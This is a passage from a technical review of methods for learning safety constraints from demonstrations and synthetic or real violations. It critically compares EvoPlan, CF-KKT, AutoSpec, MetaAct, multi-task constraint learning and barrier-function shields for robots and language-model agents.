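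Some of the improvement comes from a memory buffer. Suppose the policy first tries to pass an obstacle on the left, and the learner forbids that side. The next policy avoids the left, so the new data contain no states there, and further network updates may make that side look allowed again. Peng and Billard call this constraint forgetting. Their program therefore saves the states that look most clearly forbidden in each round and reuses them as negatives in later rounds. It saved half of the states classified as forbidden in Point-Circle, a third in Point-Obstacle and a fifth in Ant-Wall.

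Without the buffer, the overlap score in Point-Obstacle was still fluctuating after two million training steps. In Ant-Wall, the buffer made little difference, probably because a single straight wall is easy to relearn. But a harmless state in the buffer can keep influencing the rule for many rounds. Saving only the clearest cases reduces that risk.

Peng and Billard also found that a wrong cut-off can distort comparisons between methods. Anwar and colleagues had concluded that their method learned constraints better than a plain classifier because it led to policies with higher reward. When Peng and Billard reran the original code on HalfCheetah, the two learned regions overlapped equally well with the true one. The difference in reward came from policy training. Where the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier's output settles at 0.5, but the training procedure still penalised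 that output, and the penalty kept growing. With a cut-off of 0.2, the penalty levelled off and the reward caught up.

The 2022 benchmark also evaluated constraints through the policies trained with them, so the rule its plain classifier learned may have been less fragile than it appeared.

### Choosing negatives by distance

The same researchers soon dropped the assumption about equal proportions, writing in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) that it could be unrealistic. Instead, they compute each generated state's average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states and treat the state as a violation only if this distance exceeds a threshold. They then train an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and the states treated as violations.

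This would fix the example at the start of the section. With k = 1, the negatives at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 m from the closest demonstration. The harmless passes at 0.45 and 0.7 m are only 0.05 and 0.1 m away from one. A threshold of 0.15 m keeps the three real violations and drops both harmless passes, so the halfway limit returns to 0.4 m. A threshold of 0.25 m would also drop the violation at 0.3 m, and the limit would fall to 0.35 m, which is too lenient.

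Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky, but they think some such parameter is generally unavoidable because many rules fit the same data. When signals have different units, they rescale each signal and select a fixed percentage of the most distant states.

They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than the comparison methods in four environments. But the distance test treats unfamiliar behaviour as suspect, just as methods without negatives do. If a generated path passes a pedestrian at 3 m, it is 2 m from the nearest demonstration and is labelled a negative with high confidence. The reward filter removes some of these cases, because a wide detour seldom earns more reward than the expert's path. The method also assumes that every demonstration obeys the rule, so it has no protection against experts who break it.

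### Checking altered recordings

CF-KKT's check has no equivalent for negatives made from real recordings, because nobody knows the true rule. The 2022 benchmark avoided this problem by adding its own constraints to simulations and training experts to obey them. Researchers could test *EvoPlan*'s ten procedures in the same way by choosing a clearance rule, recording simulated experts who obey it, altering the recordings with each procedure and counting how many of the altered recordings break the rule. This would measure how often each procedure fails to produce a violation of the invented rule, but not whether that rule resembles what bothers pedestrians.

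Traffic law can settle some cases, such as running a red light, which a program can verify from the colour of the light and the position of the car. The other driving example from Nukapotula and colleagues, suddenly closing in on the vehicle ahead, is less clear, because this also happens to a careful driver when the car ahead brakes hard. Judging it requires knowing which driver caused the gap to shrink and whether enough room remained.

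For pavement etiquette, the most direct check would be to have people watch replays of original and altered recordings, in random order and without knowing which is which, and judge whether the robot behaved acceptably. The originals matter because a rater who objects to, say, a third of them is applying a stricter standard than the operators did. *EvoPlan*'s human review covers only the finished formula, so it would not reveal whether some of the negatives show acceptable behaviour.

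Glossop and colleagues came closest to such an audit when they had raters check 220 generated endings, but the raters judged whether each ending matched its instruction, not whether it was a violation. A sample of that size would also be too small for *EvoPlan*. Its ten procedures and the language model would each supply 20 of the 220 recordings, so a measured rate of 70% for any one of them would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to about 6 points would require about 200 recordings from each, or 2,200 in all.

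A cheaper check, which needs no raters, is to make negatives from half of the operators' recordings and compare them with the other half. Suppose a program changes a recorded pass from 1.0 to 0.7 m and labels it a violation. If another operator regularly passes people at 0.7 m in similar conditions, the label is probably wrong. This check can identify harmless negatives, but it can't confirm real violations, because a behaviour may be missing from the other recordings only because those operators never had a reason to do it.

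## What synthetic negatives add to a learned rule

A synthetic negative can be a real violation and still leave the learned rule unchanged. In the example of the four recorded passes, the tightest rule already forbids anything closer than 0.5 m, so adding a pass at 0.1 m as a violation has no effect. To measure what the negatives contribute, researchers have to fit the rule again without them and compare the two rules, preferably on behaviour that wasn't used to fit either one.

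### EvoPlan with and without altered recordings

Nukapotula and colleagues made this comparison for *EvoPlan*'s pavement rule by fitting four rules to SCAND, the dataset of pavement recordings. They fitted one with the usual search, using demonstrations and altered recordings, and another with the same search, using demonstrations alone. They fitted the other two with TeLEx and percentile bounds.

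They scored each rule in four main ways:

- the share of demonstrations it accepts
- the share of altered recordings it rejects in the weakest class, meaning the kind of violation it catches least often
- the share it flags of 1,696 contacts between an agent and a person in HA-VLN-CE, a simulator in which agents navigate around moving people
- the share it accepts of 2,599 stretches of movement in that simulator without any contact.

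| Rule fitted with | Demonstrations accepted | Weakest class rejected | Contacts flagged | Contact-free stretches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and altered recordings | 78.3% | 45.7% | 51.8% | 77.7% |
| Same search, demonstrations only | 98.3% | 0% | 47.7% | 79.0% |
| TeLEx | 93.2% | 2.6% | 49.9% | 78.8% |
| Percentile bounds | 0% | not applicable | 100% | 42.8% |

The altered recordings seem to make a large difference to the weakest class, but this comparison favours the search that used them. Its objective rewarded rejecting those kinds of alteration, and the test uses the same collection of recordings, while the other methods never saw an altered recording. The 45.7% is therefore evidence that the search can learn from its negatives, but not that the resulting rule is closer to what pedestrians or operators want. Even with that advantage, the rule misses more than half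 of the weakest class.

Nukapotula and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of demonstrations accepted and the share of altered recordings rejected. It is 0.824 with negatives and 0.846 without them. Combined with the acceptance rates in the table, these figures imply that the search rejected about 87% of altered recordings with negatives and about 71% without them. Most of the alterations were evidently so far from normal driving that a rule fitted to the demonstrations alone rejected them. Adding negatives raised the rejection rate by 16 percentage points but lowered the share of demonstrations accepted by 20 points.

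The simulator contacts are a fairer test because none of the rules was learned from them. The rule learned with negatives flagged about 70 more of the 1,696 contacts than the rule from the same search without negatives, and raised about 34 more false alarms in the 2,599 contact-free stretches. Compared with TeLEx's rule, it flagged about 32 more contacts and raised about 29 more false alarms. Nukapotula and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, so it is hard to tell whether the small gain over TeLEx would appear in another sample.

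The three rules that accept most demonstrations each miss about half the contacts, which is surprising if they require roughly half a metre of clearance. The simulator's measurements may partly explain this. Nukapotula and colleagues, using the same simulator, count any collision it registers while the recorded clearance is below 1 m. A rule with a half-metre limit would miss a contact recorded at 0.7 m.

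The clearest drawback of the negatives is that the learned rule accepts fewer demonstrations. The learner is supposed to treat every demonstration as acceptable, but the rule with negatives rejects more than one in five. The exception for crowds, which the search added to catch one kind of alteration, may explain some of these rejections. It forbids passing a lone pedestrian at 0.5 m, which some operators may have done.

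The percentile bounds flagged every contact, but they also rejected every demonstration, so they are useless as a rule. This can happen if the limits come from percentiles of individual moments. If a limit excludes 1% of moments, a recording of 1,000 moments would cross it about ten times. A stronger baseline would have set the limits so that, say, 95% of whole recordings satisfy them.

### Clauses, thresholds and missing classes

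The altered recordings affected which clauses mattered in the rule much more than they affected the clauses' thresholds. The thresholds barely moved when the size of the alterations changed, and the methods without negatives found thresholds within 2 cm of *EvoPlan*'s. An engineer who needs only a separate limit for each signal could therefore get nearly the same thresholds from the demonstrations alone.

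To see what happens when designers overlook a kind of violation, Nukapotula and colleagues removed every alteration of one class from the training data and fitted the rule again. They then measured how much of the improvement in detection from the altered recordings remained. Suppose a rule detects 50% of a class when trained on demonstrations alone, and 80% when also trained on every class of alteration. If it detects 65% when trained without that class, it has kept half of the 30-point gain.

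| Class removed from training | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|
| Clearance | 53% |
| Social | 57% |
| Density (clearance that doesn't suit the number of people) | 4% |
| Kinematic (such as speed or turning) | 10% |

Removing the synthetic negatives does less damage for clearance and social rules, because the demonstrations already provide most of the protection. For the density and kinematic classes, almost all of the gain disappears. Altered recordings are therefore most useful for the classes of violation they include, and they do little to make up for a class that was left out.

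A missing signal can reduce detection as much as a missing class of negatives. Without the count of people, detection of density violations fell from 76% to 36%. Without the signals that distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles, detection of social violations fell from 90% to 33%, although detection of clearance violations stayed at 97%. A search through 819 candidate combinations of existing signals improved detection by only 0.1 percentage points, so combining them was no substitute for better signals. A learned rule that misses a kind of violation may therefore need better signals rather than more negatives.

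### Counterfactuals and optimality terms in CF-KKT

CF-KKT learns from synthetic negatives and from the assumption that the expert behaved optimally. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues trained CF-KKT's constraint network with seven combinations of loss terms on the five simulated robots.

They used two measures. The ranking score, usually called AUC, is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen forbidden state a higher value than a randomly chosen allowed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The acceptance rate is the share of transitions in the archive of possibly unsafe behaviour that the learned rule allows, which should match the share that the true constraint allows. The table gives the average ranking score and the range of acceptance rates for five of the combinations:

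| Trained with | Ranking score | Archive accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for rejecting demonstrations or scoring them far from zero | 0.51 | 43–48% |
| The same penalties and counterfactuals | 0.65 | 1–15% |
| Optimality terms without counterfactuals | 0.56 | 39–99% |
| Counterfactuals alone | 0.78 | 0% |
| Full CF-KKT | 0.75 | 20–68% |
| True constraint | – | 26–77% |

The counterfactuals supply most of the information about which unfamiliar states are worse. A network trained on them alone ranks states better, on average, than the full method does. But it forbids everything in the archive, because nothing in its training objective rewards allowing a state. Training on the optimality terms alone produces rules that are too permissive on four of the five robots.

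The acceptance rate can be misleading without the ranking score. The network trained only with penalties on the demonstrations comes within 16 percentage points of the correct acceptance rate on average, closer than the network with all the optimality terms, which misses by 23. But it accepts nearly the same share of the archive on every task, and its ranking is close to chance, so it barely separates forbidden behaviour from acceptable behaviour. Full CF-KKT misses by 12 points and also ranks states fairly well.

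Zhang and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals and optimality terms correct each other's failures. This is true of the averages, but the ranking scores for individual robots are less tidy:

| Robot | Optimality terms only | Counterfactuals only | Full CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.458 | 0.907 | 0.831 |
| BlockedAnt | 0.522 | 0.904 | 0.616 |
| BlockedHopper | 0.481 | 0.802 | 0.602 |
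| HalfCheetah | 0.976 | 0.655 | 0.993 |
| Walker | 0.382 | 0.624 | 0.705 |

Adding the optimality terms made the ranking worse on Ant, BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, but on HalfCheetah they accounted for nearly all of the ranking performance. In a separate benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared the optimality terms alone with three other ICRL methods. The resulting policy broke the constraint less often than two of them and did about as well as the third. But that test used HalfCheetah, the only robot on which the optimality terms rank states well without counterfactuals.

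Policies trained with the counterfactuals-only rule hardly functioned. On HalfCheetah and Walker they committed no violations but earned slightly negative rewards, compared with 2,338 and 410 for full CF-KKT. On BlockedAnt they earned about a ninth of the full method's reward and committed ten times as many violations. The counterfactuals-only rule rejected every archived transition, so the usual training procedure had no archive data to learn from.

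This failure may be due more to the cut-off than to the counterfactuals. A network that ranks states well but rejects all of them might be usable with a cut-off set to accept, say, 95% of demonstrated states. None of the seven combinations tests this simple correction. It might not work, because a network trained without demonstrations could give expert states high scores too, but testing it would show whether the optimality terms achieve anything that a better cut-off could not.

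Zhang and colleagues did not train policies with the optimality terms alone on the five robots, so the ablation doesn't measure how many violations the counterfactuals prevent. They did test another way of selecting counterfactuals, which kept the best-scoring quarter of runs instead of every altered run that scored higher than the expert's. Average violations rose on all five robots, for example from 17.6 to 27.3 steps per episode on BlockedHopper and from 54.3 to 84.6 on HalfCheetah. The increases support the original filter, although on these two robots they are smaller than the spread between runs.

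### Correcting rules with labelled violations

Someone with recordings of real violations doesn't have to guess what an operator would have refused to do. Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or moving a simulated robot. These agents make many mistakes, so recordings of their violations are easier to find.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, start with safety rules that experts wrote and correct them with labelled traces. A trace is a record of what an agent did in one session, and a person marks the whole trace safe or unsafe without having to find the action at fault. The program repeats four steps:

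1. Apply the current rules to every trace and collect the mistakes, which are unsafe traces that the rules allow and safe traces that they block.
2. Use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical formulas that fit examples, to find the simplest conditions that distinguish the missed unsafe traces from the wrongly blocked safe ones.
3. Turn those conditions into possible edits, such as adding an exception, dropping a condition or adding another rule.
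4. Keep the best edit if it improves the score on the labelled traces. Otherwise stop.

In one of their examples, a rule against network calls blocks harmless scripts that fetch software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords, because the check doesn't detect how the script reaches the network, so the program adds a rule against scripts that both read credentials and contact an outside host. The program needed a labelled example of theft to find that combination, whereas a generator of synthetic negatives would have needed a designer or language model to think of it.

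Ma and colleagues tested the method on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots:

| Domain | Rules | Unsafe traces missed | Safe traces blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Experts' | 1 | 31 |
| Running code | *AutoSpec* | 0 | 2 |
| Household robots | Experts' | 35 | 0 |
| Household robots | *AutoSpec* | 3 | 4 |

The improvement is large, but the figures are a poor guide to how the rules would handle new traces. Ma and colleagues say they tested on traces kept out of training, but the published rates for the household robots imply that the test included 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe trace in that dataset. For code, the figures imply 38 unsafe traces for the experts' rules and 48 for *AutoSpec*'s, so the two sets of rules don't seem to have been tested on the same traces.

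The code traces were also easier to separate than real ones might be. The unsafe traces came from a benchmark of risky operations. GPT-5.1-Codex, a language model, generated the safe ones and was instructed to make them resemble the risky categories without triggering the security conditions from which the rules are made. The synthetic traces in this test were therefore the acceptable ones, and they avoided many of the borderline cases where a rule is likely to go wrong.

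### Learning from failed and successful runs

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcome of each task instead of manual labels. Its agents act in text-based environments, including ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, and WebShop, an online shop. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the run immediately.

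A language model receives failed and successful runs and proposes a rule by filling in one of six fixed forms, such as "do this before that". A compiler turns the form into a guard that blocks actions, and another program replays the guard over old runs. It accepts the rule only if the guard would have

- blocked at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs
- blocked no more than 15% of the useful actions in successful and partly successful runs
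- blocked no more than 10% of the actions in the successful runs.

The replay needs no new runs and no further calls to the language model.

A learner needs demonstrations of acceptable behaviour even when it has real violations, because bad behaviour alone provides no evidence of where acceptable behaviour begins. In an early WebShop experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave the language model only failed runs, and the rule it proposed wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones. CF-KKT's network had a similar problem when it trained on counterfactuals alone.

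With both kinds of run, the share of episodes that broke a target rule fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop. Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guard they had used to block them, so the drop to zero is less impressive than it seems. The task scores, which rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop, are better evidence that the rules were useful.

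Zhao and colleagues also gave agents the rules in plain language instead of enforcing them. The agents broke the rules about as often as before, in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes and 39% of WebShop episodes. So a learner can find the correct rule and state it clearly without making an agent safer, if the agent is free to ignore the rule.

Task outcomes are easy to collect as labels, but they measure task failure rather than danger. A delivery robot that pushes through a queue and arrives on time has completed its task, so this method would treat the run as a good example. The problem is worst for rules that make the task harder, because breaking them makes success more likely. Alternatives that earn more reward are best at revealing these same rules.

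### The price of real violations

The language model used about 487,000 tokens (pieces of text) to write rules for 23 types of ScienceWorld task, or about 21,000 per type. The need for failures is a much bigger limitation than this token use. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent nearly always completed, the method had no failures to learn from and produced no rules. Methods that learn constraints from human operators face the same shortage of failures.

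More recorded failures would not be enough to produce a rule for every task type. The method produced accepted rules for only 10 of 30 ScienceWorld task types, and the types with and without an accepted rule had about the same number of recorded failures, with a median of two. In 71% of rejections, the proposed rule would not have blocked any action in the failed runs. The language model often described what had gone wrong but could not turn its description into a rule that applied to the recording.

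Wrong labels mostly caused the replay check to accept fewer rules. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels used in the check, the share of proposed rules that passed fell from 64% to 41%, while the share of passing rules that turned out to be harmful rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. Accepting fewer rules leaves more behaviour unregulated but seldom blocks the right action.

An agent can also collect its own violations while it works. Over 100 consecutive WebShop tasks, an agent that began without rules and learned them along the way broke them in 13% of episodes, compared with 31% for one that did not learn. The agent still had to make mistakes to learn from, which is harmless in a simulated shop, but a robot learning this way on a pavement would have to crowd or hit people first.

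Ma and colleagues suggest a safer source of labels. Many agents ask for permission before a doubtful action, and each approval or refusal can serve as a label. Refusals are especially valuable because they show what a person objects to without the action being carried out. But the experiments used manual labels, so they didn't test how reliable these approvals and refusals are. People may refuse an action because it is slow or unnecessary, or approve one without reading it.

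A real violation is also more useful the closer it is to the limit. In the example of the four passes, a collision shows only that the limit is above zero, so it could be anywhere up to 0.5 m. If the operator refuses a proposed pass at 0.45 m, only 5 cm of uncertainty remains. A program could propose a pass at the middle of the remaining gap each time, and six consistent answers would narrow 50 cm to less than 1 cm. Valiant had this arrangement in mind when he gave his learner an oracle to judge invented examples. Each synthetic negative would then be judged by a person instead of being assumed to be a violation.

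None of these experiments compares real and synthetic violations on the same rule, but Nukapotula and colleagues already have the data to do so. They could replace the altered recordings with half of the 1,696 simulator contacts, refit the pavement rule and test it on contacts from other episodes. If the new rule flagged many more than 52% of them without raising more false alarms, the problem would be the altered recordings. If it did no better, the cause would more likely be the signals, the form of the rule or the search.

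## Whether learned rules hold for other tasks, machines and policies

A learned rule can accept every demonstration and reject every violation, and still be wrong for another robot. "Keep at least 0.5 m from people" may be the norm the operator had in mind, or it may only describe how one operator stayed safe on one route with one set of brakes. Both readings predict the same behaviour while the original robot repeats the original job, but they predict different behaviour when an engineer changes the task, the machine or the policy that chooses the actions.

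### Other tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues introduce rules that several tasks share with the example of a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. They treat the ICRL loop as a game. One player trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current rule allows, and the other picks the rule that penalises this policy most heavily compared with the expert.

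With a single task, the best move for the player who picks the rule is to forbid everything the expert did not do. If the expert only ever made toast, for example, the learned rule forbids opening the dishwasher. This happens because training usually rewards a policy for some randomness, which gives it at least a small chance of entering every state it can reach. The expert entered only a few of those states.

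Kim and colleagues pool the tasks to prevent this. Each task keeps its own reward and policy, but all the tasks share one rule, which has to allow what the experts did in every task. A recording of someone washing up shows that opening the dishwasher is allowed. No expert in any task breaks a plate, so the rule can still forbid that.

They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze of 10 × 10 cells. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. The ten tasks started at the top or bottom left and ended in different cells of the right-hand column. Counting the cells in the published maps of the learned rules gives:

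| Rule learned from | Cells marked as wall | Wrongly marked | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 51 | 15 | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten single-task rules | 52 | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| Anything forbidden by any of the ten | 69 | 33 | 10 of 10 |
| Ten tasks pooled | 36 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The pooled rule matches the true maze in every cell. Combining ten already learned rules did not help, because each had its own false walls. Kim and colleagues did not try forbidding only the cells that all ten rules forbid. That would suit the problem better, because one safe visit is enough to show that a cell is allowed.

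The policies in this test faced the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations. For new tasks, Kim and colleagues offer two theorems. One gives conditions for recovering the exact rule, including as many different experts as there are combinations of state and action, or 400 for 100 cells and four moves. Each expert must be optimal and held back by the rule, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues consider these conditions too demanding.

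The other theorem assumes that old and new tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution. With enough tasks, policies trained under the learned rule are then, on average, nearly as safe and as well rewarded as the experts. Halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many tasks. This guarantee is more realistic, but it holds only on average, so the robot could still be dangerous in a rare task. It also doesn't cover a kitchen robot that moves to a hospital.

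### Keeping several candidate rules

Even with demonstrations from several tasks, more than one rule may fit. In the earlier grid example, either a ban on B or a ban on C could explain the operator's detour from S to G. Most learners choose between such rules using a built-in preference, such as forbidding as little as possible. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, instead keep a varied set of rules that explain the demonstrations and let an engineer choose. An engineer who knows that C is an open doorway could then discard the ban on C.

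Their method, ExICL, has to check many candidates, and training a new policy for each would take too long. It works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on recordings from experts and non-experts. Such a model turns random noise into a plausible trajectory through many small corrections.
2. For each candidate rule, steer the corrections towards higher reward and away from whatever the rule forbids.
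3. If the resulting trajectories differ from the expert's, adjust the rule and try again. If they match, add the rule to the set.
4. Search for another rule, with an extra term that favours rules unlike those already in the set.

In three simulated mazes, ExICL's average cost was between 0.00 and 0.01, compared with 0.02 to 1.20 for ICSDICE, the method that learns from an archive of possibly unsafe behaviour. On HalfCheetah, ExICL collected a reward of 5,298 before any violation, compared with 2,315 for ICSDICE. On a four-legged robot, the two methods performed equally well.

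These results support ExICL's method of fitting a rule more than the idea of keeping many rules. For the maze scores, Zhao and colleagues used the rules learned with the strongest preference for forbidding little. They showed that rules in the set lead to different behaviour, such as one that made a walking robot lift its foot higher. But they fitted the rules separately for each environment and did not test whether an engineer could pick the rule that would hold in a new environment.

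### Other machines

Even with perfect data from every task, the learner may learn the wrong rule for another machine, because careful drivers avoid not only collisions but also driving towards a wall too fast to stop.

A vehicle travelling at speed v with a maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Take a light robot that can brake at 4 m/s², and a heavy one with the same braking force and twice the mass, which can manage only 2 m/s². A collision is unavoidable once the wall is closer than the following distances:

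| Speed | Light robot | Heavy robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.125 m | 0.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.125 m | 2.25 m |

Control engineers distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube. Here, the failure set contains only the states where the robot has hit the wall, while the tube also contains every state from which the robot can no longer avoid a collision. The failure set is the same for both robots, but the tube is larger for the heavy one.

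Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. They start from the fact that "never hit the wall" and "never enter a state from which you must hit the wall" produce the same optimal driving, so you cannot tell from recordings of optimal driving which instruction the driver was following.

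The theorem then describes a single round of the ICRL loop. It assumes that

- the expert never fails, and otherwise maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so visits every state from which failure is avoidable
- the learner trains the same kind of policy without any rule, and this policy visits every state
- a classifier that can represent any function of the state learns to separate the two perfectly.

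The best classifier gives each state s the score

log(how often the learner visits s / how often the expert visits s).

Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the learner's is positive, so the score is infinite and the state is forbidden. Both frequencies are positive everywhere else, so the score is finite and the state is allowed.

No human driver visits every safe state, but Qadri and colleagues point out that using several tasks makes the coverage assumption easier to meet, because only the combined demonstrations have to cover the safe states. Where coverage is poor, the learner will also forbid safe states, so at best it recovers the tube. The tube is also defined for the worst possible gusts and slips. An expert who meets only mild ones may drive through the edge of the tube unharmed, and the learner would then allow those states.

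Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to get past a round obstacle. An agile version could reverse at a speed of 0.9 and a sluggish version at only 0.1. Disturbances could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. They collected about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starts and goals, and applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method. They also computed the true tubes with a standard solver.

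The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the learned regions resembled the tubes. The evidence for this resemblance is mainly visual, since the accuracy chart from Qadri and colleagues, according to its caption, makes a comparison with the obstacle itself. For the agile car, the tube and the obstacle are nearly the same. They suggest that this is why earlier studies, which often used agile robots, seemed to show that the method recovers the true constraint.

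### Moving a rule between a light and a heavy robot

If engineers apply the rule learned on the heavy robot to the light one, the light robot has to stay at least 1.0 m from the wall at 2 m/s, although 0.5 m would be enough. This is safe, but in a narrow corridor it may leave the robot with no permitted way through.

In the other direction, the result depends on how engineers enforce the rule. Suppose the heavy robot is moving at 2 m/s, 0.6 m from the wall. It satisfies the light robot's rule, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s. A shield that checks only the present moment would let it reach this position. A policy trained to obey the rule at every step would learn to brake 1.0 m from the wall, because braking any later would lead to a violation. A transferred rule therefore needs a check that looks ahead by at least the new machine's stopping time, which is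 one second here.

In the braking example, the heavy robot has to start braking at 1.0 m whether it is avoiding the wall or the light robot's tube, so the light robot's rule doesn't make it more cautious. This contradicts Qadri and colleagues' claim that a rule learned from a moderately agile machine makes a less agile one too cautious. The rule also adds no caution whenever the less agile machine has no manoeuvre that the more agile one lacks, because the less agile machine's tube then contains the other's.

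As future work, they propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a rule on each of several machines and forbidding only the states that every rule forbids. The combined rule would allow a speed of 2 m/s at 0.7 m from the wall, for example, because the light robot's rule allows it, even though the heavy robot's rule forbids it. In the braking example, the combined rule could never be more accurate than the one learned on the robot with the best brakes.

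### Barrier functions from demonstrations

The tube is useful for protecting a single machine, because a robot that stays outside it can always avoid failure. Yang and Sibai (2025) use the result of Qadri and colleagues for this purpose in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*.

A control barrier function B(x) gives each state x a number that is zero or positive in the states where the robot should remain. In each of those states, and slightly beyond them, the robot must have some available control for which

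(rate of change of B) + α·B ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts with B at or above zero can keep it there.

Suppose a robot can change its velocity instantly, B is its distance from an obstacle in metres, and α is 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, but only 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away. A safety filter leaves the controller's command unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. Distance alone would not work as B for a vehicle that needs time to brake, because no command meets the condition when the vehicle is 0.1 m from the obstacle and approaching at 2 m/s. Such a vehicle's barrier function has to be negative throughout the tube.

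Yang and Sibai learn such a function from demonstrations, a known model of the machine's motion and a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. Run the reference controller from random starting points and use the current learned constraint to label each state safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network on these labels as the barrier function.
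3. Run the reference controller again with the barrier function as a filter.
4. Retrain the constraint to tell the resulting states from the expert's.

To save time, their main experiments trained the barrier function only in the last round and used a simpler search for safe commands before that. The next table compares the result with a barrier function trained on the true safety labels, and with ROCBF, an older method that labels the states at the edge of the demonstrations as unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of collisions, then the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

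| Task | Learned labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with instant velocity changes | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

Yang and Sibai's results are comparable to those with true labels for the pendulum and the car, as they say, but their quadrotor crashed more than ten times as often. Training the barrier function in every round reduced its crash rate to 9.3%.

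The method also has the weakness of single-task learning. The simplest robot's demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle, and the learned constraint wrongly forbade open space further away. Engineers cannot simply move the finished filter to another vehicle either, because the model of the machine's motion is part of both the training and the filter. Each of the four tests used the machine that had supplied the demonstrations.

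### Other policies

*EvoPlan* provides the most direct test of a learned rule on policies that had no part in producing it. Nukapotula and colleagues used one rule, learned from recorded driving, to shield a simulated car on the Bench2Drive benchmark, and the pavement rule to shield two indoor navigation policies in HA-VLN-CE, the simulator with moving people. They did not retrain any of the policies.

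Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, drove the car. About once a second, it received the camera image and chose to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. With the strict version of the shield, collisions fell from 14 to 4 and red-light violations from 13 to 3, while completed routes fell from 32 to 30. The benchmark's overall driving score rose from 63.0 to 65.6.

Nukapotula and colleagues tried six settings of α, the weight their shield gives to the policy's own preferences. Every setting did better than no shield, but the collision counts were small and varied between 4 and 9 with no steady trend, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The red-light result also partly reflects the designers' choice of violations, since one of the alteration procedures made cars run red lights. The withheld-class test suggests that such gains may not extend to kinds of violation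 the designers left out.

Indoors, they tested PointNav, a pretrained navigation network, and a smaller network without memory that had learned to copy PointNav's decisions. Each policy ran through 1,839 episodes with and without the shield, with the same people and rooms. The last column is what remains after the two published percentages:

| Policy | Shield | Reached the goal without hitting anyone | Ended in a collision | Neither |
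|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | off | 58.7% | 38.1% | 3.2% |
| PointNav | on | 57.6% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| Smaller network | off | 32.1% | 30.1% | 37.8% |
| Smaller network | on | 32.7% | 5.2% | 62.1% |

The shield prevented about half of the collisions that ended PointNav's episodes and five-sixths of those that ended the smaller network's. Success rates hardly changed, so most episodes in which it prevented a collision still ended without the robot reaching its goal. This was safer for pedestrians, but the shield did not help the robots get past them.

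### What the shield contributes

The shield replaces an action that would break the learned rule with a better one, but only if the robot would otherwise come within 1.0 m of a person or obstacle during the next five steps. The designers set the distance for this proximity gate by hand. The shield's predictions assume that people keep walking at the same velocity.

An early version of the gate checked only the clearance in front of the robot one step ahead. People crossing from the side accounted for 65% of the remaining collisions. Nukapotula and colleagues dealt with this by extending the check to five steps ahead and all directions, without changing the learned rule.

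The shield also received every person's true position from the simulator. A real robot has to estimate positions from cameras and laser scanners, which can miss people or place them wrongly, and an error of 20 cm matters when the limit is 50 cm.

Only one of the pavement rule's 17 clauses, the 0.5 m clearance limit for a person in front, determined the outcomes of these tests, so the experiments show little about whether the other clauses transfer. The simulated agents can also stop almost at once, and the unavoidable-failure result implies that a clearance limit should transfer most easily to such machines.

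An engineer could have set a clearance limit of 0.5 m without any demonstrations. Nukapotula and colleagues compared their shield with no shield and with other values of α, but not with the same shield enforcing a hand-set limit. If that version prevented as many collisions, the shield's prediction and substitution would explain the reduction, and learning the rule would have added little in this test.

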